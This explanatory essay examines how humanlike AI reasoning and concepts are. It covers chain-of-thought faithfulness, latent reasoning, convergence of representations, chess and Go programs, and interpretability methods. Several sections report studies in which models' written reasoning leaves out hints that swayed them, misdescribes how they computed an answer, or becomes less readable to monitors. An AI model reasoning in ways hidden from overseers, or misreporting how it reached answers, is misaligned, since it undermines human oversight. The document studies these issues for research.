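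A long enough calculation has to go through the text, but people may not be able to read it, since the tokens could be in a private code. The main reason to expect plain language is that models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. Words in a chain of thought should therefore mean roughly what they mean to people, and the reasoning often follows the pattern of a written human argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this to weaken if other kinds of training come to shape the text more. They also point out that a readable step shows an intermediate result but not how the model computed it. For example, a model may write "312" halfway through a solution without showing how it multiplied 13 by 24.

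### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what happens inside such a step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built a more readable approximation of the network out of features and traced which features led to which others when the model answered "36 + 59 =".

The answer came from two parallel paths, neither of which carried a one. One used rough sizes to estimate a total of about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so the rough path only has to narrow the total to a range of ten. Between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5.

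When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had used the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens to get 95. That method is correct, but the trace showed a different one. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from texts that explain it, and separately learned to do addition by predicting what comes after the equals sign.

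The study shows that a model may be unable to report what happens within a single run. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had much the same difficulty when they denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice. The study doesn't show that a chain of thought is false, because the model gave its explanation after it had answered. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" first, it can use those tokens in later runs, and the written steps may be the ones that produce the answer.

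The hidden method is partly humanlike. People also estimate a total and check the last digit, but they would be less likely to do both at once and combine the results without working out the tens exactly.

### Hints that models do not mention

Researchers can test a chain of thought without looking inside the network by adding something to the prompt that changes the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A), and the models then chose (A) more often on new questions. In another, the user suggested an answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy across 13 tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong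 answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned what had biased the model.

Those models had not been trained to reason at length before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the test on two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude's did in 25% of cases and R1's in 39%.

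The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the models mention hints more often at first, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

These results are compatible with the argument about long calculations. Adopting a professor's answer doesn't take a long chain of steps, so the network can do it within a run, just as it adds 36 and 59. If the argument is right, models should reveal more when they can't do the task without writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that tested this and found that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a reader. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports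 that in experiments on four newer models, from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, the reasoning sometimes failed to inform a reader even though the model needed it to reach the answer.

How much the written steps reveal also depends on the type of question. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained small language models to rely on hints and then tested whether other AI models could detect this from the output. The hint was always the correct answer, and a case counted only if the model gave a different answer without it. One problem was to find how many days it takes to write three books of 400 pages at 20 pages a day. The correct steps are 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 / 20 = 60. If a model's steps mistakenly lead to 50 but it answers 60 because the user suggested it, a reader can spot the mismatch. Reading the steps helped these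 other models considerably on problems of this kind. It helped less on common-sense questions, where several lines of reasoning can support the same answer and a model can easily write one that fits the hint.

Many hint experiments use multiple-choice questions, where such arguments are often easy to construct. A rate like 25% therefore applies to one kind of influence on one kind of question, not to all chains of thought. Mentioning a hint also doesn't make a whole chain of thought faithful, since the model may still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning.

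How often models mention hints doesn't always change along with other measures of their reasoning. Developers sometimes train models to reason more briefly, because long chains of thought are slow and expensive. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained this way acknowledged biasing factors about as often as before, but that their written reasoning mostly became a poorer guide to how they would answer related questions.

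### When training rewards only the answer

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training raises the probability of everything it wrote in the attempts that reached the right answer. If developers reward only the answer, a clear argument gets no more credit than a muddled one. An odd word that appears in successful attempts also becomes more likely, whether or not it helped.

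The Chinese company DeepSeek ran a fairly pure version of this experiment, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning. Training rewarded correct answers and putting the reasoning between the right markers, but not readability. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning also became hard to read and mixed languages.

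To correct this in the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of readable examples, then rewarded it for the share of words in the question's language. The reward made the reasoning more consistent but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read.

Reasoning written only in English can also drift from normal usage. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, quote many examples from OpenAI's o3. The model used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "illusions" far more often than people do and in senses that were hard to pin down, sometimes repeating them in ungrammatical strings. A reader could guess the meaning from context in some places, but in others it was unclear whether the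 words meant anything. Its answers to users were in normal English.

Reinforcement learning does not inevitably cause this drift. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found in December 2025 that training at the scale used then had not made models' reasoning much less informative to a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also describes a training method that substantially restored informative reasoning in models whose reasoning other training had degraded, and improved it somewhat in undamaged models. It argues that a chain of thought is a learned representation like any other inside the network, and that its contents depend on the pressures that shaped it.

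### Does the odd text do any work?

Strange text could be useful to a model in at least two ways. A word might have acquired a private meaning, so that "vantage" stands for an idea the model uses later. Or the text might have no meaning but allow the network to do more computation. The text might also be useless, and persist because training reinforces every token in a successful attempt.

One way to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to remove some of it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, which suggests that the illegible parts contributed to its answers. But when Jose sampled many attempts at the same questions, the less legible attempts were no more likely to be right. Removing the illegible parts also disrupts the readable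 argument around them, so I would expect accuracy to fall somewhat even if they were useless.

A gentler test is to reword the reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Models Use Their Scratchpad Like We Do?*, Roger (2025) had another model paraphrase the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained a model on the paraphrases. It did about as well as one trained on the original text. If the exact wording had carried hidden information, paraphrasing should have removed it and made the trained model do worse. Claude's reasoning was already quite readable, though, so the result may not apply to o3's.

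There is good evidence that meaningless text can help a model answer correctly. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately. It got 45% right without filler and 51% when the prompt included filler before the answer, such as a list of counting numbers. Models released before 2024 showed no such gain.

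The filler adds positions, which the network can use to do more work in parallel. It doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps by much, since every position has the same number of layers. It also can't have stored intermediate results as written notes, because its wording was fixed in advance. Strings of repeated words in a chain of thought might also help by adding positions. If so, a reader would learn nothing about the calculation from understanding the words.

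None of these experiments shows conclusively what o3's vocabulary was for. DeepSeek's small loss of performance is also ambiguous. Mixing languages may have helped R1-Zero reason, or the loss may have come from adding a second reward, which often makes a model do slightly worse on the first.

### How much can models solve without writing?

Researchers measure what a model can do without a chain of thought by making it answer immediately. How much writing out the steps helps depends heavily on the task. Ferreira and colleagues trained versions of a small Llama model, with about a billion weights, to answer with and without written steps. On school maths problems, the version that wrote its steps got 61.9% right, compared with 25.5% for the version that didn't. On common-sense questions, the version without written steps did better, by 68.3% to 62.9%. These questions mostly test what the model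 knows and may require little calculation.

Larger models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, estimated in December 2025 that Opus 4.5 could, with no written reasoning, answer about half of the maths problems that take a person three and a half minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, links this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at that stage is perplexity. If a model gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is

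(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 4,

which means that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without text, and that some changes of architecture helped too. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation.

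A connection like this makes sense because people leave out many steps when they write, and a model predicting the next word of a solution must often fill in the missing steps within a single run. Models that predict better should be better at filling them in. Models with lower perplexity also tend to differ in other ways, such as size, so a correlation alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from better prediction.

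The history of OpenAI's models makes the finding more significant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its internal perplexity measurements. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that they changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 onwards. On this reading, most of the progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, including training models to reason in writing, so models improved largely by making better use of text that people could read. More recent progress has also come from pretraining, which improves what models can do without written reasoning.

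The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the scores, and it admits it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts this. Wang and colleagues also call the ability to reason without text an imperfect proxy for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning accurately, although it depends less on doing so.

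### Models that reason in activations

Developers can also design a model so that it doesn't need to reason in text. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds the activations from its last layer back in as the next input, instead of choosing a token at the end of each run. After several such steps, it returns to writing tokens and gives its answer. The activations can carry far more information than one token, and the model usually needs fewer steps, so it uses less compute.

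The drawback is a much longer hidden calculation. The table applies the formulas of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to a model with 50 layers that takes 1,000 steps of reasoning. It leaves out the logarithms, which are similar for each design, and assumes that nobody can read the activations.

| Design | What one step passes to the next | Longest hidden chain, in layers or steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | A written token | 50 |
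| Recurrent network | A token and some activations | 1,050 |
| Latent chain of thought | Activations | 50,000 |
| Memory of activations kept between conversations | Stored activations | No limit |

So far, latent reasoning has performed worse than written reasoning on arithmetic. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tested an early version, Coconut, on the small language model GPT-2. GPT-2 solved 34.1% of school maths problems with Coconut, 42.9% with written steps and 16.5% with neither. Ferreira and colleagues found a smaller gap with two later methods, CODI and SIM-CoT, which scored 55.5% and 56.1%, compared with 61.9% for written steps.

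CODI and SIM-CoT both train models on written reasoning. CODI trains one network to solve problems with either written or latent reasoning, and pushes its activations just before the answer to be similar in the two cases. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that has to reconstruct each written step from the matching latent one. A model trained this way may keep some of the structure of a human argument, though there would be less pressure to keep it if the model learned latent reasoning from rewards alone.

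Coconut scored 97.0% on a puzzle that required finding a path through a web of logical relations, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues found signs that a single latent step could keep several possible next moves open at once, whereas a written chain has to commit to one. This resembles a search that explores many branches in parallel, and it is less like a person's reasoning than the text it replaced. The puzzle was artificial and the model tiny, so these results are weak evidence about large models.

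Text diffusion models draft many tokens at once and revise the whole draft repeatedly, so how much of their reasoning is hidden depends on whether people can read the intermediate drafts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that Google's DiffusionGemma has 28.6 times the opaque serial depth of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't read the drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests of readability: whether a reader can answer questions about the reasoning from the drafts, and whether training pushed the drafts to resemble human text.

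A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it chooses a token, as the Sokoban network does before each move. This adds depth without adding weights. According to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), reports in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used such a design, known as recurrent depth, alarmed safety researchers. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers had also noticed the model doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

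The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka doubted that looping was responsible. In an article that 华尔街见闻 published in translation as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, he argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. In the GPT-5.6 family, for example, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. Raschka is right that a short chain of thought isn't evidence of hidden reasoning. But OpenAI's documentation acknowledged that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and fewer mistakes wouldn't obviously explain that.

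The same article quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, looping can have added only modest hidden depth. Most of the growth in what OpenAI's models can do without writing out their reasoning would then have to come from using their layers better, which fits what Wang and colleagues found about pretraining.

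## Do systems become more or less humanlike as they improve?

Systems become more humanlike in some ways as they improve and less humanlike in others. AlphaZero's network learned many of the concepts people use as it went from random play to strong play. But some vision and language models match human data less well once they pass a certain level of performance, and superhuman Go programs make mistakes that no good amateur would.

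### Olah's curve

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah expects AI systems to become more humanlike and then less so as they improve. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah confirmed in a comment that the summary was accurate.

The curve plots how easy a model is to interpret against how capable it is. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Linear regression, for example, gives each input a weight that anyone can read. Somewhat larger models are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones instead. As models approach human performance, their concepts become clearer and more familiar. Beyond human performance, the concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien.

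Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. This bears only on the rising part of the curve, and Daniel Filan doubted even that in a later review of the post. Researchers can search for the image that most strongly activates a unit in a network, but if they search widely enough, the result is often unrecognizable. Filan took this as a sign that people don't really know what such units represent.

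When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero would sit on the curve, Olah guessed, as "wild speculation", that the program had abstractions that Go players lacked but that people could understand with effort. "Alien" therefore covers concepts that people could learn with a lot of work, as well as any they could never learn. Hubinger thought the fall in the curve might disappear if the person interpreting the network had help from other AI systems.

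### Why would different minds share concepts?

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis would explain the rise. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that keeps only what matters to the rest of the world. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is nearly all anyone needs to predict how it will affect the rest of the machine. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the idea into three claims: small summaries of this kind are possible in our world, everyday human concepts are such summaries, and a wide range of minds will arrive at the same ones.

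If the strongest version were true, Olah's curve might never fall, because human concepts would already be about as good as concepts can be. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* calls this quite unlikely, especially in areas where people have little experience. For instance, people have poor intuitions about quantum mechanics, which plays no visible part in daily life.

One objection is that people don't all share the same concepts, even though their brains are far more alike than a brain and a neural network are. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island while sailing between two others and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency stop, but sometimes it doesn't exist.

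Wentworth has answered similar objections by saying that minds needn't all use the same abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. But he thinks natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, so two people who do have an intuitive concept of snow will have the same one. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the hypothesis less useful for predicting which abstractions a machine will use. A machine with different needs could use a different selection from the set, including some that people have never needed.

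Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a prediction that is easier to test. They argue that as neural networks grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from photographs and others from text. They give three reasons:

- There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few tasks well.
- A larger network is more likely to find the best solution, if there is one.
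- Neural networks favour simple solutions, which rules out needlessly elaborate ones.

They also show mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. In that world, certain networks learn to rate the similarity of two things by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

log [*P*(*a* and *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))].

Suppose lemons appear in 1% of scenes, something yellow appears in 10%, and both appear in 0.8%. If the two were independent, they would appear together in 0.1% of scenes. The actual rate is 8 times that, so their similarity is log 8. If every scene has exactly one photograph and one description, and neither loses any information, a network will learn the same similarities from the photographs as from the descriptions.

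Real photographs and descriptions lose information. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that words may not capture the experience of a solar eclipse. They suggest that convergence will be limited by how much information the two sources share.

The hypothesis also predicts that machines will resemble one another, but it implies humanlike concepts only if people have learned the same statistics. People seem to have done so at least for colour, since language models that learned only from text place colours about as far apart as people perceive them to be.

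### How far have the networks converged?

Huh and colleagues tested their prediction on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they compared the ten other images that a vision model treated as most similar with the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to that image's caption. If three of the ten match, the score is 0.3. Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

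Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this overstates the agreement. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because there is nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million. The models then shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred, though this was still thousands of times better than chance.

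Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, stayed much higher, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so the size of the collection can't be the whole explanation. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference.

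The link with capability has also weakened. In the original trend, language models that scored higher on tests also matched vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues added recent language models and found that this no longer held for tests of knowledge and reasoning, though it partly held for tests closer to predicting ordinary text. They kept the vision models fixed, and larger ones might have continued to converge.

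Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure). It concludes that much of what models share comes from their design and the statistics of their data. This is a good reason to compare any similarity score with an untrained baseline. It is weaker evidence that training makes models' concepts less alike, because two untrained networks could look alike just by passing on their input in similar ways.

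The best recent evidence for convergence is an experiment that changed a model's output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the change in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation roughly aligns these changes across language and vision models. The paper takes the change for a word from a text-only model, rotates it, and adds it to the activations for one region of an image in a model that handles both images and text. The second model then names a different object in that region. Object names are mostly broad categories, so this result is compatible with the coarse agreement Koepke and colleagues found.

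There is some evidence that the structure shared by vision and language models resembles human judgement. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that this structure reflects subtle distinctions people also make.

### Which concepts might become alien?

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo gives three reasons to expect an AI's concepts to differ from people's. There may be many ways to divide up reality, and people's way reflects their own needs and brains. Some concepts may also be more useful than any that people have. Finally, the world may be very unlike people's picture of it, so a machine that models it better would think about it differently. The first reason implies a difference at every level of ability, while the other two imply one that grows as systems improve.

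Del Rivo expects this to affect some concepts more than others. A more advanced system probably won't find a much better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. In physics and mathematics, people keep replacing their own concepts with better ones, so a machine that overtakes them is very likely to invent more. Other concepts, such as the pawn in chess, are made for a particular purpose, and nothing in nature forces anyone to have them. Del Rivo expects advanced systems to invent many concepts of this kind in areas that people haven't thought about.

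Chess gives some reason to doubt that the concepts AI systems develop for a particular task will usually be alien. AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts from the rules alone, so a shared task can lead humans and AI systems to the same concepts even when those concepts don't come from nature. The 2026 AI proofs that mathematicians have studied closely also relied mostly on known methods, though language models might invent more of their own as they improve.

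### Who plays like whom?

In chess, researchers can count how often a program picks the move that a person played. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) found that Stockfish matched about 33% of the moves made by players rated 1100 on Lichess and about 41% of those made by players rated 1900. Leela did somewhat better, matching at most about 46%.

They then trained nine networks, called Maia, on human games, each using players from a different narrow rating band between around 1100 and around 1900. Each network predicted moves most accurately for players near its own band, with a best accuracy of about 52%. Allie, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), reached about 56%. It also learned how long people think and when they resign, and it searches for longer in positions where a person would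 think for longer. Allie can compete with grandmasters, so a program can learn to play like people without being weak.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Suppose that 60% of players in some position choose move A and 40% choose move B, which is better. A program that always plays A matches 60% of them, and a stronger program that always plays B matches only 40%, even though B is a move that many humans find. Stockfish also matches strong players more often than weak ones, presumably because strong players find the best move more often. As an engine improves, it could therefore match beginners less often and grandmasters more often.

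### Turning up the skill

MAIA-3, the latest version of Maia, takes a player's rating as input and predicts how someone of that strength would move. Changing the rating changes the skill the network imitates without changing its weights. Litman (2026) used this in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* to investigate where in the network the calculation happens.

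Litman switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth of the calculation is then

Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect.

If heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 2 and heads in layer 5 have a total effect of 1, the average depth is (4 + 5)/3 = 3. If the effect in layer 5 rises to 2, the average becomes (4 + 10)/4 = 3.5, even though the effect in layer 2 is unchanged.

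The main test used forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. As Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average depth for knight forks increased by 0.88 layers, out of eight. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it increased by 0.52 to 0.55 layers. The average depth rose at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces, though almost two thirds of the increase for knights came below a rating of 1200. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two deeper heads, at least one of which follows the way knights move, contributed four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700.

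The calculation also moved deeper for blunders, to which the network assigned lower and lower probabilities as the rating rose. The network's growing confidence in good moves therefore doesn't explain the shift.

Litman notes that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise, and that the shift to deeper layers goes in the same direction. But a layer is a stage of computation, not a move. If deeper layers meant looking further ahead, the shift should have been larger for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one, and it wasn't. A simpler reading is that predicting strong players requires more specialised calculations. Because MAIA-3 learned to imitate people, the study covers only human levels of skill and can't show what happens beyond them.

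### When better models match people less

Studies of vision have found something like Olah's rise and fall, but the peak can come early. In one common test, people see an image and two distorted copies and say which copy looks closer to the original. *Do Better ImageNet Classifiers Assess Perceptual Similarity Better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) examined how well networks' activations predict these answers. Networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted the answers better up to a point, after which better recognition tended to go with worse predictions. AlexNet, the network that Olah found harder to interpret, was already known to do well on this kind of test. Networks can apparently become easier to interpret while the similarities they measure become less like the ones people see.

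Language models show a similar pattern with reading times. People take longer to read surprising words, and a word's surprisal is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A probability of one in eight gives 3 bits. Oh and Schuler (2023) found that surprisal predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, then got worse. They also found that surprisal from larger models fits reading times less well, partly because it underestimates how long people spend on names. Larger models have been trained on so much text that they give low surprisal to names that slow readers down.

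As vision networks improved, they came to label pictures with conflicting shapes and textures more as people do, even though many got worse at judging which pictures look alike. Earlier networks relied heavily on texture, so they might label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant, whereas people call it a cat. In 2023, Google researchers reported that a vision network with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

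### The Go programs that missed a circle

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go AI KataGo. Their program gets KataGo to build a group that forms a closed loop, then slowly surrounds the loop. KataGo doesn't defend it in time and loses a huge number of stones.

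The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person, and 72% when KataGo ran 10 million. More search helps, but the network that guides the search and scores its positions apparently has the same blind spot.

KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, but the attacker doesn't play Go well and loses to amateurs. This pattern would make no sense if skill at Go were a single quantity, but we would expect it if KataGo is missing one idea that people have. Strong human players could also learn the attacker's trick and use it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

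Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, including these two. In one, KataGo's developers had started some of its training games from positions that contained such loops. In the other, an attacker and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. Both worked well against attacks that the program had trained on, but newly trained attackers still beat it.

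| Defence | New attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on loop positions | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Training on loop positions | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Small group inside the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long loop with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |

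The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, but loop attacks beat that too. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself is unlikely to explore positions with these loops.

To a person, the new loops were only slightly different from the old ones and no harder to defend against. If KataGo had learned the general idea that a loop can be captured like any other group, it should have coped with them. It seems to have learned particular shapes instead. KataGo's problem here is a confused concept rather than the alien one that Olah's curve would suggest for a superhuman program.

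The strange mistakes of strong Go programs don't show that the programs became less humanlike as they improved. Suppose a weak program makes 95 mistakes that people also make and 5 that they wouldn't. If training removes 90 of the first kind and none of the second, the share of mistakes that look alien rises from 5% to 50%, even though their number hasn't changed. People probably notice the strange mistakes of strong systems partly because so few ordinary ones are left.

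### Questions that are easy for people

Language models make strange mistakes too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

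The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8%. Nearly every model could solve nearly every group at least some of the time, so most failures came from unreliability rather than a complete lack of the skill. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

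These figures are weak evidence of how often models make alien mistakes in general, because at least one of five models had to fail each original question during the test's design, and the designers also wanted questions where failure would seem absurd. But in a comparison of 12 models, consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so the best models make far fewer of these mistakes than the worst. In this respect, models have become more humanlike as they have improved.

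But improvement has been uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that models with better overall scores on visual tasks were still poor at counting, with accuracy between 4.6% and 27.5%. Before it added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed the same 16% of its 2,876 questions in every run. When models from different developers fail on the same questions, they are becoming more like each other without becoming more like people.

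### What makes the comparison difficult?

Most of these systems learned from data that people made, so their humanlike concepts may come from the data and not from the task. Self-taught programs such as AlphaZero and KataGo avoid this problem, but they play only board games. Researchers also tend to choose designs and goals with human abilities in mind, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this could push systems towards humanlike representations.

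The result also depends on which people serve as the comparison. Stockfish plays more like a person rated 1900 than one rated 1100. A language model trained on far more text than any person has read may seem alien compared with an average reader, but less so compared with someone who knows the subject. The human standard also changes over time. Go players now choose the same moves as strong programs more often than they used to, so a program could come to look more humanlike without changing.

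Once a system surpasses human skill, there are often no human labels to compare it with. Where labels do exist and a network disagrees with them, it may be wrong, right for a reason people would accept once they saw it, or right for a reason nobody could follow. All three cases lower the match to human data, but the falling part of Olah's curve concerns only the last two. To tell those two apart, researchers have to try teaching people the network's concept, as Schut and colleagues did with four grandmasters.

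## Can interpretability tools read concepts that people do not have?

Interpretability tools can read some concepts that people do not have. Researchers have worked out that a small network adds numbers by turning them into angles, a method nobody taught it. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the task was very simple. In large language models, researchers can find features without a list of human concepts, but they usually describe these features with short English labels, which often leave out what makes a feature distinctive.

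### What each tool assumes

| Tool | What researchers have to supply | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A human concept and labelled examples of it | Any concept that nobody thought to label |
| Sparse autoencoder | The assumption that activations are sums of a few features from a long list | Concepts that don't fit this form, or that people can't name afterwards |
| Circuit analysis | A task, and a mathematical form in which to look for the algorithm | Algorithms that look like a mess in that form |

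Sparse autoencoders deal with a problem called superposition. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a list of features and rebuilds the first network's activations from a few of them at a time. Training reduces

(squared error in the rebuilt activations) + λ × (total strength of the active features),

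where λ sets how strongly to favour using little of the list. Suppose a layer's two activations are 1.2 and 1.6, and the list contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second rebuilds the activations exactly, with a total strength of 2.8. Using 2 of the third also rebuilds them exactly, with a total of only 2, so training favours that.

Researchers don't have to name a concept in advance to find it in a model. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, does not define a feature as something people understand, because models may have concepts that people don't. He gives the example of units in image recognition models that puzzled researchers because they responded to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. This turned out to be a good way to detect the edge of an object, since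 the background is often out of focus. Few people would have thought to build a probe for it, but it is easy to understand once someone explains it.

A sparse autoencoder can still miss concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes several ways this can happen. The method can split one concept across several features, or miss a concept that is rare in its training text. Some concepts may also have a structure that no single feature captures, such as a curved surface or a pattern over time.

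### A network that adds with angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. A clock works modulo 12. Nine hours after 5 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because 5 + 9 = 14 and 14 leaves a remainder of 2. On a clock, the network's method would work like this:

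1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. Five becomes 150° and nine becomes 270°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1).
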